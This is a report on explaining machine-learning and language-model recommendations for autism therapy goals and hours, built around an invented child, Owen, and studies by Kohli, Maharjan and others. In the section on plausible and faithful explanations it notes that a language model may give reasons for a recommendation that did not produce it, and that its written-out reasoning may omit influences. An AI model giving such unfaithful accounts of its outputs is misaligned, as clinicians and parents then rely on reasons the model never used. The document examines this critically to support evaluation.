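# Explaining AI-generated treatment and education plans for children with developmental disorders

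## Treatment plans, the people who act on them, and what can be explained

Developmental disorders begin in childhood and affect how a child learns, communicates, moves or behaves. They include autism, intellectual disability, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and disorders of language and coordination. Two children with the same diagnosis may need quite different help, so clinics and schools write a plan for each child. Some programs now use the records of earlier children to recommend therapy goals or a weekly number of therapy hours, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, draft education and behaviour plans. A person still has to accept, change or reject the software's output, and an explanation should help that person decide.

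Most of the software concerns autism. *A research agenda to improve the lives of autistic people*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, cites federal figures showing that autism now affects 1 in 31 US children, up from 1 in 150 in 2000. The usual treatment is applied behaviour analysis (ABA), which teaches skills in small steps and rewards the behaviour the therapist wants to see more often. The Wall Street Journal's *Parents Are ‘Flying Blind’ in an Exploding Autism-Therapy Industry* (2026) describes ABA as the default therapy for children, with uneven quality and little guidance for parents.

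ABA has also become expensive. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) published spending figures in a guide for states, the *State Medicaid & Children’s Health Insurance Program Applied Behavior Analysis Toolkit* (2026). Public insurance programmes for families with low and modest incomes paid about $1.94 billion for ABA in 2021 and $10.1 billion in 2025, an increase of 421 per cent. The number of children with an autism diagnosis who received ABA rose by 189 per cent over the same years, so spending per child grew by roughly 80 per cent. More hours of treatment explain only part of that increase, because the average child with autism in ABA received 17.33 hours a week in 2025, 22 per cent more than in 2021. In *Autism Care Should be Measured by Outcomes, Not Hours*, Debbie Witchey (2026), who heads an association of behavioural health insurers, compares the 421 per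 cent rise in spending with a 67 per cent rise in children "receiving services". But the 67 per cent figure covers autistic children who received any Medicaid service, and most of them never had ABA.

### What the plans contain

A treatment plan is a written set of goals, methods and hours of therapy for one child. In ABA, a behaviour analyst usually writes the plan and then supervises the technicians who work directly with the child. Behaviour analysts are certified and have at least a master's degree. CMS expects the plan to give assessment results, measurable goals for the child and caregiver, a baseline for each goal and the level at which it counts as mastered. The plan should also set out the activities, the weekly hours, how long treatment will last and how it will taper off. The agency advises states to look for identical wording in different children's plans, which suggests that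 a clinic has copied one plan many times. Software that drafts plans can make such copying easier.

US schools instead use the individualised education programme (IEP), a legally binding plan of goals and services for a pupil with a disability. The federal rules in eCFR's *Individualized Education Programs* require it to describe the child's present performance, set measurable annual goals and state how the school will measure progress. It must also list the services the school will provide, with their frequency, location and duration, and these should be based on peer-reviewed research as far as practicable. The IEP must explain the extent of any time the child will spend away from pupils without disabilities.

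A behaviour intervention plan is narrower, and it includes an explicit guess about why the child behaves as he does, which the other two may lack. Staff first carry out a functional behavioural assessment. They record the behaviour and what happens before and after it, then infer its purpose from the pattern. The purpose is typically to get something or to escape something. The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Functional Behavioral Assessments to Create Supportive Learning Environments* (2024) describes a pupil who keeps talking during silent writing because writing is hard. The plan then breaks the assignment into smaller pieces and teaches the pupil how to approach a difficult task. If staff had misread the talking as a bid for attention and sent the pupil out, they would have let the pupil escape the writing. A full plan also names the staff responsible, the changes to the classroom,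 the replacement skill to teach and the measure of success.

An invented child makes this concrete. Owen is five, autistic and about to start kindergarten.

| Part of the plan | Entry for Owen |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Two-word phrases; language score of 10 out of 100; about six outbursts a day, mostly when an adult ends his train play; flaps his hands when excited |
| Communication goal | Asks for a break or more time, by word or picture card, on 8 of 10 occasions (now 1 of 10) |
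| Dressing goal | Puts on coat and shoes without help on 4 mornings of 5 (now 0) |
| Still-hands goal | Sits through ten minutes of group time without flapping (now two minutes) |
| Therapy | 20 hours of ABA a week for six months, plus practice at home with his parents |
| IEP | Ordinary kindergarten class; speech therapy for 30 minutes twice a week; annual goal of playing with one classmate for five minutes |
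| Behaviour intervention plan | Likely purpose of outbursts: to keep the trains. Staff give a two-minute warning, teach the "more time" card and grant the extra time when he uses it |

Suppose that software proposed the 20 hours and the still-hands goal.

### Who has to decide what

Owen's behaviour analyst is the reviewer in the strict sense, because she must accept, change or reject the recommendation and is responsible for the result. She has to judge whether the goals suit him and whether 20 hours is too many or too few, then revisit both when the data come in. For the school plans, the reviewers are his teachers. They need to know what to do when the trains are put away and there are twenty other children in the room, and federal rules entitle them to be told their specific responsibilities.

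His parents have a right to sit on the IEP team, and the school must take whatever steps are necessary for them to understand the meeting, including hiring an interpreter. They also have to weigh the therapy itself, because twenty hours a week takes time from a five-year-old's play, sleep and family life, and they will have to continue the practice at home.

The insurer or state Medicaid agency decides whether the treatment is medically necessary, usually before it begins and again at each renewal. Witchey argues that a request for many hours should explain why this child needs them, what improvement to expect and how to measure it. These requirements are sensible, though insurers also save money when they approve fewer hours. Witchey notes that providers have the opposite incentive, because one organisation may assess the child, recommend the hours and collect payment for them. Plans written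 by people often lack these reasons too. State and federal audits collected by CMS found at least $198.4 million in improper payments for autism services, and weak support for medical necessity was a recurring problem.

The IEP rules put the child on the team "whenever appropriate", so a five-year-old like Owen may never be included. But he decides every afternoon whether to cooperate, and his distress or boredom is evidence about the plan. An explanation for him might be a picture timetable and an honest answer about when he gets the trains back.

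### How software arrives at a recommendation

The programs that recommend hours or goals learn from records. Each record contains features, which are pieces of information about a child, such as age or language score, and a label, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce. For an hours recommender, the label might be the weekly hours a clinician prescribed. The model starts as a formula with arbitrary weights. The computer compares the formula's predictions with the labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. The developers then test the model on children whose records they held back from training.

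A toy version for Owen might end up as:

hours = 12 + 1.5 × (outbursts a day) − 0.1 × (language score)

With six outbursts and a score of 10, that gives 12 + 9 − 1 = 20. Real models are usually far more complex, but the label plays the same role. Here the label is the number of hours prescribed, so the model has learned to predict what clinicians prescribe, and nothing in its training measured whether 20 hours helped any child. This matters a lot in ABA, where people whom CMS consulted worry that clinics prescribe high hours as a standard approach and do not tie them to outcomes. A model trained on those clinics' prescriptions would reproduce that pattern. Developers can choose a different label, such as whether the child mastered a goal, but children who received more hours differed from the others to begin with, so the hours may not explain a difference in results.

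Developers train a language model on enormous quantities of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, and then adjust it further so that people find its answers useful. To draft an IEP, the model takes the teacher's request, generates a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. If the teacher asks why it chose a goal, it generates its stated reasons the same way. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. That text can influence the answer, but it may leave out other influences.

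### Four questions, and two ways to answer them

Someone who asks for an explanation of Owen's 20 hours may want to know what affected the output. The usual answer is a feature attribution, which gives a number for how much each feature raised or lowered the result for this child compared with a chosen baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average child in the records, who has two outbursts a day and a language score of 50, and for whom the toy formula gives 10 hours. Owen gets ten more, six because of his outbursts and four because of his language score. These numbers describe the formula, but they don't show whether outbursts ought to count for that much.

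A clinician might prefer to know which past cases the recommendation is based on. A similar-case explanation shows some of the children whose plans led to it, so an analyst can object that they were all three years old, or that none of them used picture cards. Identifying these children is difficult for the toy formula, because every child in the records influenced its weights.

Parents who ask "why" are more likely to want to know why this treatment should help this child. For Owen, the answer would be that he screams because he wants the trains and has no other way to ask, so if he learns a way to ask that works, he should scream less. The answer would also need evidence that this sort of teaching works for children like him. If a model was trained only on prescriptions, no explanation of how it works can give parents this answer.

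The plan involves at least two kinds of uncertainty. One is about what a clinician would prescribe, which the model may predict to within two hours. The other is about whether 20 hours would serve Owen better than 10, and studies conflict on whether more hours bring better results. If a screen shows "92 per cent confidence" beside the 20 hours, a reader could easily mistake confidence about what a clinician would prescribe for confidence that 20 hours is better for Owen.

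An explanation of the software can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to the reader, without being faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. This failure is hard to see from the outside. Suppose a language model adds a sentence to Owen's plan saying that he should have 20 hours because intensive teaching helps most before the age of six. Many clinicians would agree, and CMS itself says that children under six may benefit particularly from ABA, but the formula doesn't use age. If Owen's age is changed from five to nine and everything else stays the same, the software still recommends 20 hours. Changing one detail of the input in this way is a counterfactual test, and here it shows that the sentence is false as an account of the software.

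A reason that the software did not use might still be a good one. The analyst could adopt it, check it against the evidence and write it into the plan as her own. The harm comes when she does not consider Owen's age herself because she believes the software already took it into account. If the formula also added five hours for every child at one clinic, "his clinic added five hours" would be faithful and would persuade nobody, but it may be the most useful thing a reviewer could learn. Answers about what affected the output and which cases it is based on should therefore be faithful. An answer about why the treatment should help has to be true of the child, which is a different and often harder test.

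### The dispute over ABA

Any such answer raises a long-running dispute over the therapy itself. The therapy's defenders can cite considerable evidence. For *The Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress, the National Academies commissioned a review of six meta-analyses of intensive ABA programmes for children under nine. Together these covered 73 studies and 2,241 children, with some overlap, and mostly compared ABA with usual treatment or a mixture of methods. Gains in IQ ranged from half a standard deviation to more than 0.8, moderate to large by the usual rule of thumb. Gains in adaptive behaviour, the practical and social skills of daily life, ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and effects on language and communication were smaller but positive. Some of the studies did not assign children at random, so other differences between the groups could explain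 part of the gains. The committee nevertheless rejected the Defense Health Agency's position that the evidence fell short, and Air Force Times (2025) reported that it recommended making ABA a basic benefit of the military's health insurance.

The Council of Autism Service Providers (CASP), a trade association whose members sell ABA therapy, relied on the same study in 2026 when it responded to critical articles in *The New York Times*. CASP accused the newspaper of misreading a 2018 review that, according to CASP, found meaningful gains in IQ, language and daily living skills. It also conceded that the industry must address "the prevalence of bad actors". In *Protecting Progress* (2026), the Autism Society counts ABA among the services on which autistic people and their families rely, and asks for tighter oversight without restrictions on services.

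Some critics object to ABA itself, not only to bad providers. Ari Ne'eman, who studies disability policy at Harvard, argues that ABA is crowding out more effective treatments. Feldscher (2026), in *Questioning the growing use of an autism therapy that may be ineffective*, reports his view that ABA is "potentially harmful in any situation", and describes private centres that urge parents to sign up for as many as 40 hours a week whatever the child's age or needs. Many of the first children to receive intensive ABA are now adults, and WHYY's *How a therapy once seen as a victory for autistic kids* reports that many of them call it harmful or even abusive. They often object to its aims, describing a therapy that rewarded compliance and trained them to hide harmless autistic habits.

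Part of this dispute is factual, and the defenders have the better evidence on whether intensive programmes raise scores for IQ and daily skills. The review's findings on those outcomes are hard to reconcile with the phrase "frequently ineffective" in Feldscher's article. But the review covered IQ, adaptive behaviour, language, social skills and autism characteristics, not whether children were frightened or how they felt about the treatment as adults. The evidence of harm comes largely from testimony, which cannot show how common the harm is, and the favourable meta-analyses did not assess harm.

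ABA also cannot be judged as a single treatment because, as the National Academies stress, it is a set of many practices. In discrete trial training, a highly structured method, the therapist gives an instruction, rewards the right response and repeats. Naturalistic programmes teach within play and follow the child's own interests. A parent given the explanation "ABA is evidence-based" cannot tell which of these the child will get.

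### Why a goal needs a reason

Effect sizes are not enough to decide whether Owen should have a still-hands goal. A good therapist could very likely teach him to stop flapping for ten minutes, and the data would show mastery, but whether anyone should teach him this depends on what is good for Owen and who gets to decide. CMS reports that some autistic people and advocacy groups object that adults set the goals, and that these goals may aim to make a child resemble his peers when something else matters more to the child.

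The same trait can support opposite goals. The insurer Cigna has published a table that sets diagnostic descriptions of autism beside more favourable readings. It redescribes a "fixated interest" as sustained concentration and suggests using the interest to build rapport and practise new skills. A plan based on the diagnostic description would try to reduce Owen's interest in trains, while one based on the favourable reading would treat trains as the best material for teaching him. Further measurement of Owen will not settle which reading his plan should follow, although his safety, his distress and what he seems to enjoy are all relevant.

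Behaviour analysts have called this "social validity" since 1978, when Montrose Wolf proposed that goals, methods and results should all matter in real life to the person and the family. The communication goal is easy to defend by that standard, since a boy who can ask for more time gets more of what he wants and screams less. The still-hands goal needs a reason, and nobody has given one yet. If Owen hits the child next to him when he flaps, the plan should address the hitting or the seating instead. But the flapping may only look odd. Software trained on old plans may well propose the goal because earlier adults chose it for similar children, and a faithful explanation would give that as the reason. His analyst and his parents would still have to decide whether Owen needs it.

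## Recommending therapy goals from similar children

One way to choose goals for a child like Owen is to find earlier children who resemble him and copy their goals. *Machine learning-based ABA treatment recommendation and personalization for autism spectrum disorder* (Kohli, Kar and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach and a more mathematical one on the records of 29 autistic children in India aged 2 to 6. The study is small and early, but its two methods differ sharply in what they can explain.

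The records came from an online trial that ran from November 2020 to October 2021. Therapists working under a behaviour analyst assessed each child and set the goals. Parents did the teaching at home, recorded the child's responses in an app and sent in a short video every week. The researchers ran the software only afterwards, on six months of records, and compared its recommendations with the plans the therapists had already written. Two of the four authors hold shares in the company whose clinicians helped collect the data.

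Each plan consisted of domains, which are broad areas such as requesting or imitation, and targets, which are specific skills within a domain. Both methods described each child by age, sex and scores from two assessments: the SRS-2, a questionnaire about social difficulties, and the VB-MAPP, which includes a checklist of 170 milestones in language and learning. *Machine learning determination of applied behavioral analysis treatment plan type*, a study by another team, points out that trained staff must carry out these assessments first, so neither method could produce a quick recommendation when a family first arrives.

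### From three children to a list of goals

The similarity method writes each child as a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two children's vectors:

cosine(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The numerator, A · B, is the sum of the products of matching entries. ‖A‖ is the length of child A's vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For a new child, the software calculates the cosine with every earlier child, discards any below 0.5 and keeps the three highest. It then retrieves those children's domains and targets, and the clinician chooses from them.

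For example, Owen's three matches might all be about five years old and speak few words. If all three had a goal of asking for a break and two had a goal of keeping their hands still, both goals would appear on the list his analyst sees.

### When a high cosine means little

The recommended goals are only as good as the match between the children, and the cosine can be a poor measure of that match. Take two invented children, one aged 48 months with a score of 70 and the other aged 30 months with a score of 60. The numerator is 48 × 30 + 70 × 60 = 5,640, the product of the two vector lengths is about 5,694, and the cosine is 0.99. The children are a year and a half apart, which is a large gap at that age, but the formula rates them as nearly identical. It ignores the length of the vectors, so a child of 30 months who scores 45 and a child of 60 months who scores 90 have a cosine of exactly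 1. With these two measures, the cut-off of 0.5 would exclude almost nobody. Even a two-year-old who scores 90 and a six-year-old who scores 40 have a cosine of 0.69.

The usual remedy is to rescale each feature first by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the average age is 50 months with a standard deviation of 11, roughly as in the Indian sample, and the average score is 65 with a standard deviation of 10, the cosine between the 48-month-old and the 30-month-old falls from 0.99 to 0.08.

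Kohli and colleagues report no such rescaling. The SRS-2 scores are already standardised against a large population, but they are still positive numbers, and the vector also includes age, sex and the VB-MAPP total. If the researchers entered these values raw, a VB-MAPP total in the dozens would outweigh sex coded as 0 or 1. The software also ranks children on a scale from 0 to 1, which is consistent with raw positive numbers, since rescaled data would produce some negative cosines.

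One of the paper's results makes it doubtful that small differences in cosine can pick out the right three children. Precision, here the share of recommended domains that were also in the therapist's plan, was 0.64 for "similar participant A", 0.71 for B and 0.92 for C. If A was the closest match, as the lettering suggests, the recommendations from the least similar of the three children had the highest precision.

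Even with better scaling, the choice of algorithm would still affect which children count as similar. RethinkFirst's *An AI-Driven System to Predict ASD Outcomes in ABA* describes a much larger dataset, with 48 variables on 31,294 people who received ABA from 615 companies. The software sorted them into between 8 and 56 clusters, depending on the algorithm. An analyst who reads that a goal worked for "children like Owen" therefore needs to know which features and method defined similarity.

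### Goals and children as hidden factors

The alternative method is matrix factorisation, a form of the collaborative filtering that online shops use to recommend products. It starts with a table that has a row for each child, a column for each goal and a 1 wherever a child's plan contained the goal. Matrix factorisation replaces this table with two smaller ones. One gives each child a short list of numbers, x, and the other gives each goal a list of the same length, y. The software calculates x · y to predict whether a goal suits a child.

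If two numbers describe Owen and each goal, Owen's might be (0.9, 0.2), those for "asks for a break" (0.8, 0.1) and those for "names colours" (0.1, 0.9). The break goal scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the colours goal scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the software recommends the break goal.

Nobody supplies these numbers. Training finds the ones that make this total as small as possible:

sum of c × (p − x · y)² + λ × (sum of all the squared numbers in x and y)

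Here p is 1 if the child's plan had the goal and 0 otherwise. The weight c sets how much an error counts, and in this study it rises with the child's SRS-2 score, giving more weight to errors about children with greater social difficulties. The λ term keeps the numbers small, so the model is less likely to fit the existing records too closely. The computer solves for the goals' numbers with the children's fixed, then for the children's numbers with the goals' fixed, and repeats this up to 200 times. Kohli and colleagues chose 22 numbers per child for domains and 20 for targets, and held back a fifth of the entries to test the result.

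These numbers are the hidden factors. The paper compares them to skill domains such as requesting and naming, but nothing in the formula ties a factor to a domain. Rotating all the x and y lists together can change every individual number without changing any prediction, so "factor 7" has no fixed meaning. A screen that gave it as the reason for Owen's goal would be showing an arbitrary result of the calculation. A developer could look up which goals have a high value for factor 7 and name it accordingly, but the name would be a guess.

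### What agreement and mastery prove

The paper reports these averages for the 29 children:

| | Similar children | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with therapists on domains | 83% | 82% |
| Agreement with therapists on targets | 84% | 82% |
| Recommended domains mastered in six months | 84% | 77% |
| Recommended targets mastered in six months | 90% | 58% |

Agreement was weaker for some children than the averages suggest. The paper's text puts agreement for the similarity method at 65 per cent or more for every child, but its table lists 55.5 per cent for one child's domains and 58.3 per cent for another's targets.

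One team wrote all 29 plans, and therapists who work together probably favour the same goals, so any two of their plans would overlap to some extent. The similarity method recommended domain 4 for 26 of the 29 children. A program that ignored the child and always proposed the team's most common goals might have scored nearly as well, but Kohli and colleagues do not report that comparison. It would have been easy to run because, as they note, matrix factorisation with a single hidden factor amounts to such a program.

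Even perfect agreement would show only that the software reproduces what these therapists do. *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth*, a review of research and guidelines, describes Australian guidance that goals should be set collaboratively and that the approach should build on the child's strengths. A recommendation that matched a therapist's plan exactly would still fall short of this guidance if the therapist had not followed it.

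The mastery figures are less favourable to the similarity method than they appear, because no child ever followed a plan from the software. A child had little chance to master a recommended target unless the therapist had also chosen it. This makes the 90 per cent mastery figure hard to interpret. If about 84 per cent of the recommended targets were in the children's plans, it is unlikely that children were taught and mastered 90 per cent of all recommended targets. Presumably the figure covers only targets that the software recommended and the therapist taught, so it may mostly reflect how often these children mastered whatever their therapists set. Readers cannot check this because the paper gives no mastery rate for the therapists' goals as a whole.

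The comparison between the methods is also uneven. The similarity method drew on the plans of three children, while the researchers scored matrix factorisation on its top five recommendations, so a single goal could move a child's result by 20 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge this difference and add that matrix factorisation performs worse when there are few children and little treatment history. The study had no comparison group, and it would have needed random assignment to show that any child learned more than he would have with other goals. The mastery measure also includes goals of doubtful value, such as Owen's still-hands goal.

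### What the analyst can see

Kohli and colleagues rate the similarity method "Simple" to explain and matrix factorisation "Complex". They report no test of this with clinicians, but their reasoning is sound. The similarity method takes Owen's goals from three children's plans, so showing his analyst those children accurately explains where the goals came from. She can then find in their records that both children with a still-hands goal used to hit people next to them when they flapped. Owen doesn't hit anyone when he flaps, so she has a specific reason to reject the goal. Matrix factorisation, like the toy formula for hours, doesn't point her to particular records that she could check.

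Many systems show similar cases without being faithful in this way, because they make the prediction with one model and then search separately for past cases that seem relevant. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) proposes a way to trace a prediction to the training examples responsible for it, so that people can contest the prediction on that basis. It also observes that users in some earlier studies preferred other kinds of explanation over similar cases, but none of the case-based systems in those studies gave faithful explanations, so it is unclear how those users would have judged faithful ones.

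Clinicians seem to find past cases persuasive. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) asked clinicians about several ways of explaining a prediction that a patient would die in hospital. The clinicians criticised the accuracy of the similar-patient display, but it still built more trust than methods that highlight influential information. The paper concludes that explanations should include this sort of evidence.

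The analyst also cannot tell from the goals of three matching children why the therapists chose them, whether the families wanted them or how the children responded to them. A description such as "eighteen months younger, with twice as many words" would let her judge a match herself, which she cannot do from a cosine similarity of 0.99. The display should also include goals that the earlier therapists abandoned, because a list of only successes would make every goal look sensible.

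### The privacy of the children shown

A record with enough detail for an analyst to judge may also identify the child. Kohli and colleagues' published tables give each child's sex, age to a tenth of a month, recommended goals and mastery rates. They list only three girls (the text says five), so someone who knew a girl in the trial might well be able to find her row. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, reports that people find examples easy to understand but that real examples can breach privacy.

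*Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires a disguised case to remain intelligible, protect the patient and keep the signs of disease that made it relevant. The last two requirements also conflict in therapy records. If the clinic later uses Owen's record to help explain another child's plan, it can easily remove his name and birthday. But the case is informative because of his outbursts over trains, and another parent at the clinic might recognise him from those.

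Showing feature attributions instead of similar children's records does not remove the privacy risk. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studies attacks that use a model's predictions and explanations to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. Some types of feature attribution leaked a significant amount of this information. If a recommender were trained only on autistic children, knowing that a child's record was in the training data would be enough to reveal the diagnosis. A clinic could limit the harm by showing full records only to staff who are already allowed to see them and giving parents a summary of the group. That arrangement does not work for a commercial product that pools records from hundreds of companies.

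### Named difficulties and the fate of goals

Another option is to replace the hidden factors with named ones. *Personalized recommendation algorithm for rehabilitation intervention in children with autism spectrum disorder* (Shu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used checklist answers about 3,319 children and adolescents in China. Experts assigned each of the 57 items to one of five areas: sensory responses, relating to others, body and object use, language, and social and self-help skills. The model then estimated the probability that a child had a difficulty in each area. Two boys had identical totals on both of the study's rating scales, but the model estimated a 1.1 per cent probability of a language difficulty for one and 100 per cent for the other. An analyst can check each estimate against that boy's language items without seeing another child's record.

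The evidence for basing recommendations on these profiles is much weaker. The researchers grouped the children by profile and arranged the groups into possible paths of development. The most common path, which covers 2,621 of the children, puts sensory responses and relating first and language last. But the data are cross-sectional, so nobody observed a child moving along the path, and the analysis did not test whether following it helps. Shu and colleagues call for further validation. The order looks wrong for Owen, because leaving language until last would delay the "more time" card, which addresses the reason he screams. The named areas also depend on a judgement about which behaviours are dysfunctional. The study's definition of a body-use dysfunction includes hand-flapping, so the software could propose the still-hands goal for that reason alone.

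Botelho (2025), in *Using machine learning to manage applied behavior analysis objectives*, a thesis from the University of São Paulo, studies what happens to goals once therapy has begun. The models predicted whether each of 3,344 learning objectives for 438 children at a Brazilian provider would be marked "Validated", "Completed" or "Rejected". The best model was right 82 per cent of the time, and the duration of the intervention and the child's recent performance influenced its predictions most. Rejected objectives were rare, and the model predicted them least reliably. This limits its use to Owen's analyst. She can already see from her own notes that he is getting better at putting on his coat, and an early warning that another goal was heading for rejection would help her more.

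## Predicting weekly therapy hours and ranking the reasons

Owen's analyst chooses his goals and also has to decide how many hours of therapy he should have each week. For part of that decision, Forta, an American ABA provider, has trained a classifier, which is a model that sorts cases into categories. Its two categories are comprehensive ABA, which covers every area of development that autism affects and takes from just over 20 to 40 hours a week, and focused ABA, which addresses a few behaviours and takes 10 to 20. Jenish Maharjan and colleagues at Forta describe the classifier in *Machine learning determination of applied behavioral analysis treatment plan type* (2023) and use Shapley values to rank the features that influenced it most.

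The categories are coarse. Owen's 20 hours a week would count as focused, but adding one hour would make his plan comprehensive. Plans of 21 and 40 hours get the same label, so the classifier cannot help his analyst choose between 25 and 35.

### From an intake form to a category

The classifier needs only the form that families fill in when they ask for treatment, so it can make a prediction before a trained assessor has met the child. The researchers had forms for 359 patients aged 1 to 50, with an average age of about six. The questions covered schooling, behaviour, daily skills, earlier treatment, the parents' own medical history and the parents' goals. The researchers labelled each patient's plan as comprehensive or focused based on the average weekly hours that a behaviour analyst had prescribed and an insurer had authorised. There were 99 comprehensive plans and 260 focused ones.

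The team set 71 forms aside for the final test and worked with the other 288. They turned the answers into 154 features and cut these to 30 in stages. Where two features had a correlation above 0.85, they kept one. Then they added and removed features to see which ones helped the predictions, keeping at least one feature from each part of the form.

The model is a set of 100 small decision trees. Each tree makes at most two checks in a row, such as whether the child can bathe alone and, if not, whether the child is under five. It then adds to or subtracts from a running score. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. If the final score passes a cut-off, the model predicts "comprehensive".

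On the 71 test forms, the predictions compared with the actual plans as follows:

| | Actual plan: comprehensive | Actual plan: focused |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted comprehensive | 15 | 10 |
| Predicted focused | 4 | 42 |

The classifier was right for 57 patients, or 80 per cent. Answering "focused" every time would have been right for 52, or 73 per cent, but would have missed all 19 comprehensive plans, of which the classifier found 15. Reviewers should be able to see that its "comprehensive" predictions (top row) were less reliable, since 10 of those 25 patients, or 40 per cent, had focused plans in the original decision.

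The paper's main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a comprehensive plan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient with a focused one. The model scored 0.895, compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, the test group was small, and the same 30 features had reached only about 0.80 in trials within the training forms. Five further random splits of the data averaged 0.877, but they appear to have reused forms that had helped the team choose its features, which would inflate the result. The margin of error also looks too narrow. Maharjan and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 67 to 91 per cent for the share of comprehensive plans the model identified, but the approximation they say they used gives about 61 to 97 per cent for 15 out of 19.

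The researchers also report that the classifier outperformed the "standard of care", which was a formula they built from factors that professional guidelines mention, such as age, aggression and the number of goals. The formula produced 19 false alarms and the classifier 10. No behaviour analyst took part in the comparison, and analysts could not have scored worse than the classifier, because their decisions were counted as the correct answers. It would have helped to know how often two analysts, given the same form, choose the same category, but the study has only one decision per patient. If analysts agree only 80 per cent of the time, no software could do much better.

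### Dividing a prediction among its features

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the idea to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this child and its average output. The Shapley value of feature i is

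φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change in output when someone reveals feature i after the features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i.

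Two features can be added in only two orders. Suppose a model gives the probability of a comprehensive plan, and its baseline, with no information about the child, is 0.28, close to the real share in Forta's records. Owen is five and cannot bathe on his own. In this invented example, the model outputs 0.45 given only his bathing ability, 0.40 given only his age, and 0.65 given both.

| Order | Credit to bathing | Credit to age |
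|---|---|---|
| Bathing, then age | 0.45 − 0.28 = 0.17 | 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 |
| Age, then bathing | 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25 | 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The two values add up to 0.37, which is exactly the difference between 0.28 and 0.65. Much of SHAP's appeal is that its values explain the whole difference. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets to consider, but shortcuts make the calculation quick for models made of decision trees.

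The scores from Forta's model are harder to interpret than these probabilities. Because comprehensive plans were the minority, the researchers gave each one 2.65 times the weight of a focused plan in training. This common practice stops a model from fitting mainly the larger group, but it also raises the scores. A child with a real 28 per cent chance of having a comprehensive plan would tend to score about 51 per cent. If a screen showed Owen's score as "65 per cent", his parents could not conclude that 65 in 100 children like him had comprehensive plans.

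Shapley's formula also does not specify what it means for the model to "have only" his age. The model needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill in the ones it is hiding, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that. For example, a model that uses bathing and ignores age might give 0.60 to a child who cannot bathe alone and 0.10 to one who can. If half the children in the records cannot, the baseline is 0.35. The output to be explained might be for a four-year-old who cannot bathe alone, when none of the other four-year-olds in the records can either.

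If the software fills in the hidden bathing answer from children of all ages, knowing the child's age doesn't change the output, so age gets zero credit and bathing gets 0.25. If it fills in the answer from other four-year-olds only, age by itself brings the output to 0.60, and the two features get 0.125 each. A feature the model never uses can therefore get half the credit. Filling in from all ages avoids this, but it makes the calculation depend on how the model behaves for very unusual children, such as a toddler who bathes unaided. Maharjan and colleagues do not say which version they used, so some of the credit they report for age could belong to skills that come with age.

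### What Forta's ranking contains

The study's ranking combines the Shapley values of all patients in the training group. It does not explain any single patient's plan, and a feature that matters a great deal on average may matter little for Owen. Bathing ability ranked first, followed by age and past weekly hours of ABA. Patients who were older or better at bathing were more likely to get a "focused" prediction, while those with more past hours were more likely to get a "comprehensive" one.

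A list like this can reveal inputs that ought to make people uneasy, such as a parent's history of substance abuse, which was among the 15 most important features. It may matter for a defensible reason, perhaps because such a parent is less able to practise with the child at home, or its ranking may be an accident of a small dataset. Either way, a mother whose answer about her past changed her son's hours would probably want to know, and without some form of attribution neither she nor the analyst would find out.

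Other entries are easy to misread. The aggression score multiplies three answers: whether the child is aggressive (0 or 1), how often (from 0 for less than weekly to 3 for hourly) and how severely (1 to 3). A child who seriously injures someone once a month scores 1 × 0 × 3 = 0, the same as a child who has never hit anybody. For the first child, the attribution "aggression: no effect" would be correct but would badly mislead an analyst.

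Blank answers cause a similar problem. In the full dataset, 89 per cent of patients had at least one feature missing. When a feature is missing, the trees send the patient down a default branch, so a blank can change the score and receive a Shapley value like any other answer. The paper's plot marks such cases in grey, but a plain list of reasons for one child might include "bathing ability raised the score" even though his father had skipped the question.

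The paper also has a small inconsistency. One of its ten most important features is a parental goal about new ways to leave activities the child dislikes, but that goal is not in its list of the 30 features the model used. The nearest entry is a goal about new ways to express frustration. The difference would matter to Owen's analyst, because Owen's outbursts come when an adult ends an activity he likes.

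### Prescribed hours and useful hours

Like the toy formula for Owen's hours, Forta's classifier learned from prescriptions, so its Shapley values cannot show whether the hours helped anyone. The paper sometimes treats the plan a patient received as the plan the patient needed. It defines sensitivity as the number of patients correctly classified as "needing" a comprehensive plan divided by the number who "received" one. Its introduction calls the choice between the two types of plan "intrinsically subjective and inconsistent", which is a good reason to help analysts decide but also makes it hard to justify treating their past decisions as the truth. The researchers do say that only a study following new patients could show whether the software improves results.

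The patient numbers in the study raise further doubt about what the label measures. Combining its training and test groups gives this picture:

| Group | Patients | Share with a comprehensive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 115 | 45% |
| 5 to 7 | 109 | 22% |
| 8 and over | 135 | 17% |
| Autism recorded as mild | 64 | 39% |
| Autism recorded as moderate | 132 | 23% |
| Autism recorded as severe | 129 | 30% |

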